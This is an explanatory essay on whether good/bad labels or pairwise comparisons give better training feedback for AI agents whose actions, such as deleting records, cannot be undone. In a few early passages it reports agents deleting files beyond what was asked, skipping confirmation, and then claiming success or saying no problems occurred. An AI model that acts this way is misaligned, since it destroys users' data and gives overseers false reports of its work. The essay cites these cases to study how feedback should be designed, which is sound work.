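# Good/bad labels versus pairwise comparisons as feedback for agents whose actions cannot be undone

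## The two kinds of feedback, and why an irreversible action leaves only one outcome to judge

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as reading files, querying a database, sending messages or making payments. Most current agents combine a large language model, which chooses the next action, with software that executes the action and returns the result. Developers shape an agent's behaviour partly through feedback. A rater, who may be a person or another AI system, judges what the agent did, and training then makes approved behaviour more likely. The rater usually either marks a single piece of behaviour as good or bad, or picks the better of two. Both kinds of feedback suit a model that writes text. But when an agent has deleted data or moved money and cannot undo it, the rater has only one piece of behaviour to judge and no second one to compare it with.

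A hypothetical company gives an agent access to its customer database and tells it to clear out the old customer records. The agent finds 4,000 records with no activity in the past five years. It can delete them, which would be permanent because the company keeps no backup. It can archive them, which moves them out of the working database into storage where staff can still retrieve them. It can ask the manager who gave the instruction what she means by "old" and whether she wants the records gone for good. Or it can do nothing.

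Agents have already made the mistake that this instruction could cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files. In one of them, a user asked for an archive and the agent deleted the files. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when to hold back, describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash was told to archive one file and then permanently delete everything under a documents folder. The model did both without asking for confirmation, deleted the new archive along with everything else, and reported success.

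### What each kind of feedback records

At each step, an agent receives an observation from its environment and sends back an action. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training changes this rule. A *trajectory* is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. In the example, a short trajectory would consist of the instruction, a query for inactive records, the count of 4,000 that comes back, a delete command and the database's confirmation.

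A *desirability label* is a judgement that one action or trajectory, taken alone, is good or bad. It is stored as (situation, behaviour, good/bad). If the agent deletes old records and the manager objects, the data point is (clear old records, deleted them, bad). A *pairwise comparison* is a judgement of which of two actions or trajectories is better. It is stored as (situation, behaviour A, behaviour B, winner), so it needs a second behaviour, as in (clear old records, deleted them, archived them, archived them).

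Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, formalise the same distinction. Rating feedback maps one target to a number, which can be as simple as −1 or 1. Comparative feedback maps two targets to one of three relations: better, worse or equal. In practice, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, stored each comparison as two stretches of behaviour plus a weight for each, split evenly when the rater called a tie. They left out of the database any pair that the rater found impossible to compare.

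Few developers can have people judge everything an agent does in training, so they often train a *reward model*, which learns from human or AI judgements to score behaviour, and then train the policy to earn high scores from it. Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. Their reward model learned from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers behaviour A to behaviour B depends only on the difference between their scores.

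### Why comparisons became the default

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and they were equally useful for learning.

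Researchers then applied the method to language models, which suited it even better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The reward model's dataset covered 33,000 prompts. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) observes that pairwise preferences have become so common that many people read "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as "reinforcement learning from human preferences".

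All of this depends on how easy it is to get a second answer. Ouyang and colleagues treated each task as a single exchange in which the model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. The developer can get another answer by running the model again. The prompt is unchanged, the extra run takes very little computing, and the eight answers that a contractor ranks below the best one affect nobody.

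Once an agent has sent an email, it cannot try a different version on a recipient who has not read the first. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) distinguishes informational failure, such as a chatbot's wrong answer, from operational failure, such as an agent's wrong action. A user can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. The effects of an agent's wrong action persist after the conversation ends, and an early wrong action can also limit the corrections available at every later step.

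### One state, one action, one outcome

Statisticians have long faced this difficulty. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, described it using potential outcomes. For any unit (a pupil, a plot of land, a company's database on a particular morning), one outcome would follow under a treatment *t* and another under an alternative *c*. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference between the two. Holland's "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" is that nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit. A school can give a child a new year-long arithmetic course or the standard one, but it will never learn how that child would have scored after the other.

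The agent in the example has four potential outcomes from the same starting state: Y(delete), Y(archive), Y(ask) and Y(nothing). *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2018) writes the general case as a sum. Let D(a) equal 1 for the action the system took and 0 for every other action. The observed outcome is then

Y = D(delete)·Y(delete) + D(archive)·Y(archive) + D(ask)·Y(ask) + D(nothing)·Y(nothing).

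Once the agent deletes the records, Y(delete) is the only one of the four terms still observable. The other three are *counterfactual alternatives*, meaning what would have happened from the same state had the agent acted differently. A pairwise comparison of outcomes needs at least one of these alternatives. A rater can give a desirability label without any, by looking at Y(delete) and calling it bad.

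Holland also says that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, so deleting the records has no single effect. Compared with doing nothing, it tidied the database and destroyed information. Archiving the records would have tidied the database just as well, so compared with archiving, deletion only destroyed information. A manager who calls the deletion "bad" is comparing it with some alternative, but her label does not record which one.

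A longer log of past behaviour still lacks the outcomes of actions that were never taken. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) studies systems such as search engines and advertising platforms, whose logs hold feedback only for the option the system showed. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns the payout only of the slot machine he played. The data are biased toward the actions the old policy favoured, and incomplete because they lack feedback on the alternatives. A log of a thousand deletions, for example, contains no evidence about archiving. If the old policy never tried some action, even an unlimited log can leave the learner with a worse policy than it could have had.

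The outcome of an irreversible action can still be compared with an outcome from a different situation, but the comparison is harder to interpret. Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset their simulator to a chosen state, so their paired clips generally began from different states. They acknowledge that this complicates the meaning of a comparison, though their agents still learned. The problem is worse when the comparison is between two companies instead of two video clips. If archiving at one firm looks better than deletion at another, the first firm may simply have had the tidier database. Some developers conclude that their data contain no usable pairs. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), which trained agents in a simulated New York where others try to mislead them, used judgements of whole trajectories as desirable or undesirable. An agent there might reject bad advice at first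 and give in several turns later, so there was no obvious way to pair trajectories, and the researchers chose a training method that accepts single labelled examples.

### Degrees of irreversibility

A light switch is an everyday exception to Holland's problem. To learn what it does, someone can flick it on, look, flick it off and look again. This test is valid if we assume that the response does not depend on when the test happens (temporal stability) and that the first trial does not change the switch in a way that affects the second (causal transience). Whether an agent's action leaves one outcome or several to judge depends on how closely these assumptions hold.

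An *irreversible action* is one after which nobody can restore the earlier state with acceptable effort or expense. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and two recent papers classify actions by it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) borrows its categories from the theory of long database transactions. Apart from actions that change nothing, it classes actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five levels, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). Three cases matter for collecting feedback.

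| Case | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can replay the situation from a snapshot | Reversible | R1, restorable | The agent works on a private copy of the database |
| Someone can undo the action at a cost | Compensable | R2, compensable; R3, hard to recover | The agent deletes, and staff rebuild the records from last month's backup |
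| The action is permanent | Irreversible | R4, irreversible | The agent deletes, and no backup exists |

In the replayable case, the developer saves the state, lets the agent delete, restores the state, lets the agent archive, and gives both results to a rater. The pairwise comparison is then as sound as it is for text. But exact restoration is demanding. Waghmare and Sufi list three requirements: a complete record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen the changed state or acted on it. Restoration can also erase other people's work. In their tests, an agent edited a file, a second person edited it afterwards, and restoring the agent's starting snapshot erased the second person's work in all eight trials.

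When an action is hard to undo, a second attempt is possible but starts from a slightly different state. If staff rebuild the customer table from last month's backup, they lose a month of changes, and an agent that then archives the records is archiving different ones. After a permanent action, no second attempt is possible. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell from their reports how recovery went, 31% of the harm was easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort and 40% was irreversible. These shares describe publicised accidents. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so the share of permanent damage among all agent mistakes is probably lower.

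It is not always obvious in advance whether an action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 tools that agents can call, and classed 115 of the 203 that change anything as irreversible. When one of them regraded a sample with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original grade and 67 were more severe. The original counts are therefore weak evidence of how common irreversible tools are, but the regrading suggests that a first guess about what someone can undo tends to be too optimistic.

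The two classifications differ on email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, since the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because its readers still know what it said. They disagree about what counts as part of the state. A systems engineer may need to consider only the mail server, but the stricter view is better for someone gathering feedback, because the reader's reaction is usually what is being judged.

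A person's reaction can thus be permanent when the computer's state is not. Suppose the company did have a perfect backup, and staff restored all 4,000 records within the hour. The manager still spent that hour believing they were gone. If the agent now archives the records and asks for her verdict, she is judging the archive just after a fright, so causal transience fails for her even though it holds for the database. Questions change her too, since once she has explained what "old" means, she will read the next question differently. Developers can always cut back the agent's own context, as Zhai and colleagues point out, but they cannot remove what the manager remembers.

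### Three moments of judgement

A rater can judge an action before the agent executes it, just after, or once its consequences are known, and the timing determines what there is to judge.

Before the agent acts, all four options are open, and the manager can compare deletion with archiving and choose. But she is comparing two forecasts, which can be poor because an approval prompt typically shows the command and not what it will do to the files. Zhong and colleagues add that frequent prompts wear people down until they approve everything without reading it.

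Just after an action runs, there is one real outcome, but little of it is visible. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The agent's own account is a poor guide at this point. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was recorded, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and one agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Even an honest report can come too late to help. In one set of tests in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-27B cancelled one item when another also matched the request. In 63% of the runs in which it acted, its final message mentioned the other match, but the cancellation had already gone through.

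A rater who judges an action immediately is also implicitly predicting its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes foresight feedback, based on what the rater expects to happen, from hindsight feedback, given after the rater sees what happened. It argues that showing raters the consequences generally reduces misalignment. Ouyang and colleagues had the same problem with text. They at first asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

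Waiting for the consequences removes the speculation, but it makes the feedback depend partly on luck. *What and When to Distill* (2026), a paper on what kinds of feedback to use in training agents, notes that the later part of a trajectory can supply stronger supervision but contains information the agent did not have when it chose. Deleting the 4,000 records looks fine in hindsight if nobody ever needs them and bad if the deletion leads to a lawsuit, even though the agent took the same risk on the same evidence in both cases.

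The manager can therefore judge the same deletion differently at three different times. On Monday morning, reading the agent's plan, she would have said that archiving was better. On Monday afternoon the database is smaller and searches run faster, so she marks the deletion "good". In April an auditor asks for an invoice attached to one of the missing records, and she marks it "bad". Unless each label includes the date of the judgement, a learner that receives both has only two contradictory labels from the same rater.

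## What each label reveals about whether to act at all

An agent that has found 4,000 inactive records must decide whether to change the database before it decides how. The *zero point* is the score at which acting is as good as doing nothing. If every available action scores below it, the agent should leave the records alone. When an action is irreversible, a mistake about the zero point can do more harm than a mistake about which option is best. Desirability labels give some information about where the zero point is, though they also reflect the rater's own standard, while pairwise comparisons give none.

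### Comparisons fix differences and leave the zero open

Under the Bradley–Terry model, every action A in a situation has a score r(A). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the chance that a rater prefers A to B as

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

When two options have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scored option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

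Adding a constant c to every score in the situation multiplies each exponential by exp(c), which cancels from the fraction. Archiving at 4 and deleting at 1 gives archiving a 95% chance of winning, and so does archiving at −2 and deleting at −5. Both actions are useful in the first case and harmful in the second, but even unlimited comparisons between archiving and deleting would look the same in both cases. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) likewise note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant shift.

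The constant can also differ from one situation to the next. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) studies small models that pick one option from a list, such as the right queue for a support ticket. Adding the same amount to every option's score for a given input changes neither the model's choice nor the usual training losses, but it can change the result of a rule such as "abstain if the best score is below 2". Such a rule may still work on a model trained on comparisons, but its success depends on regularities that training happened to produce. Converting the scores to probabilities does not help. When Marín gave a model an alarm request and three options that did not fit it, a standard conversion assigned each option a probability of about a third, as it would for three equally good options.

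The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that a rater can always place both actions on one scale. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) shows that such score-based models are a special case in which raters are never indifferent and never torn between conflicting priorities. If a manager wants the records deleted for privacy but kept for the auditors, and she has to pick one, the learner receives the same label as it would if she had a clear preference.

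Suppose the 4,000 customers hold ten-year warranties, and the service desk looks up their records in the working database every day. Deleting the records would be a disaster, and archiving them would be a serious nuisance. On an invented scale, doing nothing scores 0, asking the manager 1, archiving −2 and deleting −5. A rater who sees only archiving and deleting prefers archiving 95% of the time. Training on those comparisons makes archiving more likely, although the agent should not do it.

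### Labels have a zero, and the rater sets it

A matching model for desirability labels replaces the second action with the rater's *acceptance threshold* t, the quality above which she says "good". If q(A) is the quality of action A, then

P("good" for A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[q(A) − t])).

An action whose quality is at the rater's threshold is equally likely to be labeled good or bad, and the chance of "good" rises with quality. If the threshold stays fixed, adding a constant to every action's quality changes these probabilities, so labels contain information about the level of quality that comparisons lack. But adding the same constant to the threshold as well leaves the probabilities unchanged. Labels therefore determine only q(A) − t, how far each action's quality q(A) is above or below the threshold t, and that threshold may not equal the quality of doing nothing.

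The table applies the formula to three hypothetical managers who agree on the quality of every option and differ only in how much they demand before saying "good".

| Option | Quality compared with doing nothing | Lenient manager (t = −3) | Manager with t = 0 | Strict manager (t = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 | 98% "good" | 73% | 27% |
| Do nothing | 0 | 95% | 50% | 12% |
| Archive | −2 | 73% | 12% | 2% |
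| Delete | −5 | 12% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

An agent that takes any action more likely than not to be labeled "good" would archive the records for the lenient manager, which is worse than leaving them alone. For the strict manager, it would not even ask. It judges both actions correctly for the middle manager because her threshold happens to be at the zero point.

The developer can correct for a rater's leniency or strictness by having her label inaction too. The log-odds of "good" equal q − t, so subtracting the log-odds for doing nothing from those for archiving removes t and leaves −2 for all three managers. This correction assumes that the rater holds actions and omissions to the same standard and that her standard doesn't change between labels. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that standards did change over many months among voters judging unchanged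 chatbots.

### How sure an agent must be before it acts

Let p be the chance that the rater will call an action good. Give the agent a reward of a for a good action, −b for a bad one and 0 for abstaining. Acting then earns pa − (1 − p)b on average, which is more than 0 exactly when

p > b / (a + b).

Doubling both rewards leaves this threshold where it was, so only the ratio of b to a matters.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has applied this rule to its Tab model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts the suggestion with the Tab key. Sometimes nobody could guess the next edit, so the model should show nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing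 nothing. By the formula, the model should make a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is at least 0.25 / (0.75 + 0.25), or 25%. The reward used in practice is more complicated, and also takes account of the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further ones.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if both figures describe comparable use, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer that they did not want. Each acceptance or rejection labeled a single suggestion as desirable or undesirable, so nobody had to compare two suggestions, and the fixed reward for making no suggestion served as the zero point.

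That fixed reward is essential. If Cursor had added 0.25 to the rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions, making them 1 and 0, the model would never have had a reason to stay silent. Subtracting 0.25 instead would have raised the threshold to 50%. The gap between the two rewards is the same in all three cases, so a reward model trained only on comparisons could learn any of the three. Changing the reward for abstaining also moves the threshold. *I-CALM* (2026) offers a language model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and, in one version, 0.4 for "I don't know", which by the same arithmetic raises the confidence needed to answer from 50% to 70%.

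For an irreversible action, b can be much larger than a. If wrongly deleting the records does 99 times as much harm as a correct deletion does good, then b = 99a and the threshold is 99a / 100a, or 99%. An agent that is 95% sure should still not delete them, because the average result would be a loss of 4a (0.95a − 0.05 × 99a = −4a).

The formula does not supply p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains and tests models on the same kind of scoring rule, warns that the incentive does not make a model aware of its real chance of being right. Rough estimates are good enough for a threshold of 25%, but a threshold of 99% requires the agent to distinguish a 2% risk from a 0.5% risk. It would take 299 similar deletions, all labelled "good", to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Collecting those labels by letting the agent delete things would mean taking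 the risk that the labels are supposed to measure.

Nor do the labels supply b. The manager may answer "bad" both to a confusing file name and to the loss of every invoice since 2019, and the learner receives the same single bit each time. Two kinds of action that she calls good 98% of the time can therefore differ enormously in what happens the other 2% of the time. Somebody has to supply the severity separately. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a controller tells an agent whether to ask, to make a change that can be undone, or to commit to one that cannot, among other options. It ranks them by

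chance of success − λ × (cost of the interaction) − η × (chance of an unauthorised irreversible action).

The formula separates irreversible errors from ordinary failures, but the designers choose the penalty weight η using their own judgement, not anyone's good/bad labels.

### Putting "do nothing" on the list

Comparisons can acquire a zero if the rater is allowed to turn down everything on offer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, borrow this idea from economists, who call it the outside option when they model shoppers who may leave without buying. Let R(A) be the score of action A minus the score of rejecting everything. With n actions on the list, the model becomes

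P(choose A) = exp(R(A)) / [1 + exp(R(A₁)) + … + exp(R(Aₙ))].

The 1 in the denominator is exp(0), the weight of rejecting everything. Adding a constant to every R now changes the predictions, because the score for rejecting everything stays at zero. In the warranty example, a manager who can delete the records, archive them or leave them alone leaves them alone about 88% of the time. From such choices, the learner estimates negative scores for both deleting and archiving, and can conclude that neither is worth doing.

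The repair relies on assumptions about the value of rejecting everything. In Rho and Lee's model, that value is the labeller's standard for the particular prompt, which may be higher for a factual question than for a poem. Rejecting every text answer usually does little harm, but leaving the database unchanged has consequences, such as missing a legal deadline for erasing personal data. The manager therefore needs to know what will happen if the records stay. Otherwise, she may use "none of these" to complain about the options rather than to choose inaction.

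The formula also assumes that adding an option never changes the relative popularity of the others. Suppose the manager is equally likely to choose archiving or doing nothing, and the agent then offers two nearly identical archiving options. The formula predicts that she will do nothing only a third of the time, although the duplicate gives her no new reason to act. Rho and Lee acknowledge that similar alternatives would need a richer model.

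Data cleaning can also distort the scores. If developers discard half of the "none of these" answers to balance the dataset, every score rises by log 2, or about 0.69, and an action that raters rejected twice as often as they accepted it appears to break even. According to Rho and Lee, HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset, let annotators mark "Neither response is valid" but removed every such example before training.

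A zero point between good and bad does not protect an agent that searches many options for the best score. Rho and Lee had a very small language model continue film reviews and simulated the labeller with a sentiment classifier plus random noise. Over 1,000 prompts, taking the highest-scoring of 32 continuations instead of a single one raised average quality, but it also raised the number of bad continuations that the reward model scored as acceptable from 104 to 210. More candidates gave the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. Generating the candidates in two batches of 16 and requiring a higher score as their number grew cut these errors to 63 and lowered average quality from 0.486 to 0.466. The experiment involved no human raters, but the mechanism would apply equally to an agent that drafts 32 plans for a database and executes the one with the highest score.

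A "both are bad" button is simpler. Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows visitors two anonymous answers and lets them choose the better one, call a tie or reject both. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes, about 17% of which rejected both answers. They assume that a voter does this when even the better answer falls below her threshold for an acceptable one. If she picks a winner, then under this model the winner was acceptable, but the loser may or may not have been. The button therefore adds a zero point to the comparisons at the voter's threshold, with the same weakness as a desirability label.

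Ties in pairwise comparisons can't replace good/bad labels, because two disastrous database commands can tie as easily as two good ones. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ties made up 30–40% of the contests in three datasets of pairwise comparisons between models, and were more common for very easy and highly objective questions. Ties seem to reflect the question more than the models.

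Developers can also include abstention among the answers they compare. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) generated 3,600 comparisons between answers to legal questions and kept the 1,220 that were not ties. When the supplied documents could not support an answer, abstaining ranked above any attempt to answer. These comparisons teach a reward model when abstaining is better, but only if someone has already determined which questions are answerable.

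Marín's results suggest that training on examples with no correct option matters more than the choice of formula. ZeroPoint fixes the score of "none of these" at zero for every input, and 30% of its training lists lacked the correct option. Most of the benefit came from training on those lists. Fixing the score at zero improved only slightly on a model that learned a rejection score from the same data. When no option was right, ZeroPoint still chose one 32% of the time, compared with 39% to 55% for three rival decision models. When there was a right option, it was worse than all three at ranking that option first. The paired tasks in *AgentAbstain* could supply suitable examples for agents. Each pair consists of a task that the agent should carry out and a version with a single change that means it should not.

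*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collected both kinds of feedback. Annotators labeled each answer safe or unsafe and also chose the more harmful of two answers, even when both were unsafe. The paper trained one model of harmfulness on all of this feedback, treating each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that scores zero, exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that comparisons outweigh labels when a model trains on both. A set of k answers has k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so five answers have 5 labels and 10 comparisons. The most harmful of several safe answers loses every comparison, so training may push its score onto the unsafe side of zero. Pandit and colleagues therefore train on labels alone. Their count overstates the imbalance, because the training formula in *Safe RLHF*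 includes both answers' labels again with every pair. But the failures they report are real. For example, the earlier model scored as unsafe a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith. They attribute errors like this one to alarming keywords, which is a separate problem from the imbalance in counts.

### Asking how much better

Even with a correct zero point, neither a comparison nor a label records the size of a difference. Comparisons are *ordinal*, meaning they record only order, while *cardinal* feedback also records amounts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this limit makes comparisons the wrong kind of data for choosing between models. Their theorem states that no training method given only ordinal comparisons can always select the model its developer would most prefer.

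The proof uses two agents and two situations. One agent asks before deleting records but writes muddled status reports, and the other deletes without asking but writes clear ones. Two companies agree that asking is better than deleting and that clear reports are better than muddled ones. The first company holds irreplaceable records and would rather have the agent that asks, while the second holds only test data and would rather have the agent that writes clearly. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method based on them must give both companies the same agent, which will be the wrong one for one of them. Good/bad labels have the same problem, because both companies would also label the same behaviours good and bad.

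Whitfill and Slocum measured the strength of preferences by asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse of two chatbot answers with the better one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgements, which they reported took 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. In one example, a labeller valued replacing an error message with a proper answer about data structures at 6.34. In another, a slightly more formal and informative explanation of the nuclear family was worth 0.13, though a plain comparison would have recorded one win in both cases.

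They then compared two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and their cardinal version fits the stated amounts instead. In the most direct test, labellers judged answers to three prompts and also said which of two whole models they preferred. The cardinal method favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and DPO in 83%. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real judgements, the methods barely differed, with the cardinal method producing the preferred answer 51.6% of the time and DPO 51.1%. Weighting each case by the stated amount widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. DPO did better on style. On Arena-Hard, a test against GPT-4, the cardinal method won only 5.9% of contests and DPO 3.8%. These results are therefore better evidence that amounts help a learner set priorities than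 that they produce a much stronger model.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that agreement among raters doesn't show how much is at stake in a comparison. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to one with it, and the same is true of dangerous medical advice, which matters far more. The Bradley–Terry model nevertheless infers strength of preference from agreement, so it estimates a bigger gap between A and B if 95% of raters prefer A than if 60% do. Most datasets also contain only one judgement per pair, so they don't directly measure how often raters disagree.

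Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a similar conclusion for unlimited, error-free comparisons. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of skills and further training as learning which skill to use for which request. For any such model and any training method, there is a goal for which the result falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills. Disagreement among raters removes this problem only if it follows the right pattern, and they prove that the problem remains under another plausible pattern. These are worst-case results and do not show that typical training fails this badly.

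When actions are irreversible, a cautious strategy can be the best overall and still lose most individual pairwise comparisons, because the caution usually turns out to be unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between pairs of correct answers, and in a substantial majority of cases it rejected the one that went back to check its work. Similarly, an agent that always asks before deleting may waste its manager's time in 99 cases out of 100, and a rater who compares outcomes case by case will record 99 losses and one win.

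Zhao and colleagues also propose adding a small number of cardinal judgements to the comparisons, which in theory is enough to keep the shortfall within a fixed factor. They suggest that these judgements could include flags on especially poor responses. Such a flag is a desirability label with a very low acceptance threshold, and a manager could reserve it for irreparable losses. How to design and calibrate these signals in practice is still an open question.

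Another objection is that people may not report amounts reliably. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues) treats strength as important but hard to measure, and describes common substitutes, such as response times and agreement between annotators, as noisy and confounded. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers stated prices without paying them, and a small check found about 67% agreement between labellers. Graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better" are easier to collect, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) estimates from the data how to use them in training. But unlike dollar amounts, these grades have no fixed ratio, so "much better" may not be worth three or four times "slightly better".

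Whitfill and Slocum's prices also don't fix the zero point. They asked what an improvement was worth, so each price measures the difference between two answers. Another of their theorems confirms that adding any constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the developer's preferences between models. A manager who would pay $2,000 to have the warranty records archived instead of deleted may still prefer to leave them where they are. Pricing each option on its own does provide a zero point. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised language models, asked people what they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, from $0 to $10, and 18.2% of the bids were $0. For an action that can do damage, the scale would have to continue below zero, so that the manager could enter −$500 for archiving the records and −$50,000 for deleting them.

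## How much information each judgement carries

A learner gains more from some judgements than from others, and information theory measures the difference in bits. *Entropy* is the average uncertainty about something before anyone looks. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 97% of the time has only 0.19 bits, because a guess of "heads" is nearly always right. If the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" with probability p, its entropy is

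H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which an observation reduces that uncertainty. The reduction is complete if the rater never errs and zero if she answers by tossing a coin, no matter how many answers she gives.

### When nearly every action is acceptable

Suppose that 97% of an agent's actions are acceptable and that a rater mislabels 5% of both the acceptable and the unacceptable ones. She then labels about 92.3% of actions "good" (0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05), so each label has an entropy of H(0.923) = 0.392 bits. Her errors account for H(0.05) = 0.286 bits of this, which would remain even if we knew whether each action was acceptable. The difference, 0.105 bits, is the information one label gives about whether the action is acceptable. This is a little over half of the initial uncertainty, H(0.03) = 0.194 bits.

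Suppose the same rater instead sees two actions drawn at random and picks the more acceptable one. Only 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 5.8% of pairs contain one acceptable and one unacceptable action. Her choice carries 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits about acceptability in those pairs and none in the other 94.2%, so the average comparison carries 0.058 × 0.714 = 0.042 bits.

| | 97% of actions acceptable | 50% of actions acceptable |
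|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about one action | 0.194 bits | 1 bit |
| One label | 0.105 | 0.714 |
| Chance that two random actions differ | 5.8% | 50% |
| One comparison of two random actions | 0.042 | 0.357 |
| Two labels, one on each of the two actions | 0.210 | 1.427 |

When 97% of actions are acceptable, a label carries two and a half times as much information as a comparison. A comparison also requires the rater to examine two actions, and labelling both would supply five times as much information as comparing them. More careful comparing would not close the gap, because even an error-free comparison carries only 0.058 bits. Labels would need an error rate of about 13% to carry that little.

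Most of the loss comes from forcing the judge to choose between actions that don't differ in acceptability. If she never erred and could also answer "no difference in acceptability", her comparison would carry 0.378 bits, close to the 0.389 bits in two error-free labels. The missing 0.01 bits would distinguish pairs of acceptable actions from pairs of unacceptable ones. This amount is small only because both actions are unacceptable in just 9 pairs out of 10,000, but in those pairs the agent should take neither action.

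Although each label carries 0.105 bits, most of this rater's "bad" labels are wrong. Out of 1,000 actions, she marks about 77 as bad, but only 28 or 29 of those are unacceptable. The other 48 or 49 are errors on acceptable actions, which are much more common.

### When every option is acceptable

When actions are all acceptable but differ in quality, a comparison gives more information than a good/bad label. Suppose an agent has drafted two versions of a message to a customer. On the Bradley–Terry model's scale, one has a quality of 5 and the other 4, and the rater's acceptance threshold is 0. The learner thinks each draft is equally likely to be the better one.

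A rater comparing two drafts picks the better one 73% of the time, which gives 0.16 bits of information about their order. If she instead labels each draft good or bad, she calls the better one good 99.3% of the time and the other one good 98.2% of the time. Both are labelled good in 97.5% of cases, and the learner then finds out nothing about their order. The labels differ in only 2.4% of cases, and the draft labelled good is then the better one 73% of the time, the same as for a comparison. Two labels therefore give about 0.004 bits on average, 1/41 as much as one comparison.

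If the rater raised her threshold to 4.5, halfway between the drafts, her labels would differ 53% of the time and together carry 0.085 bits, about half as much as one comparison. But "good" would then no longer mean "acceptable", and the learner would lose the labels' information about the zero point.

### Harms that occur once in a thousand actions

Suppose one deletion in every 1,000 destroys a record the company needs. The chance that n labelled deletions include no such case is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. If the rater misses 5% of real harms, the number rises to about 3,150.

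Identifying the harmful deletions is harder than collecting enough labels to include some. A rater who wrongly marks 5% of acceptable deletions as bad will produce about 150 false alarms in 2,995 labels, alongside about three real cases. The developer can ask a second rater to check every deletion the first marked as bad, and a third to check those the second also marked. This takes about 160 more labels. If the raters' mistakes are independent, two or three real cases should remain, usually with no false alarms. The extra labels will not help if all three raters misread the same confusing log entry.

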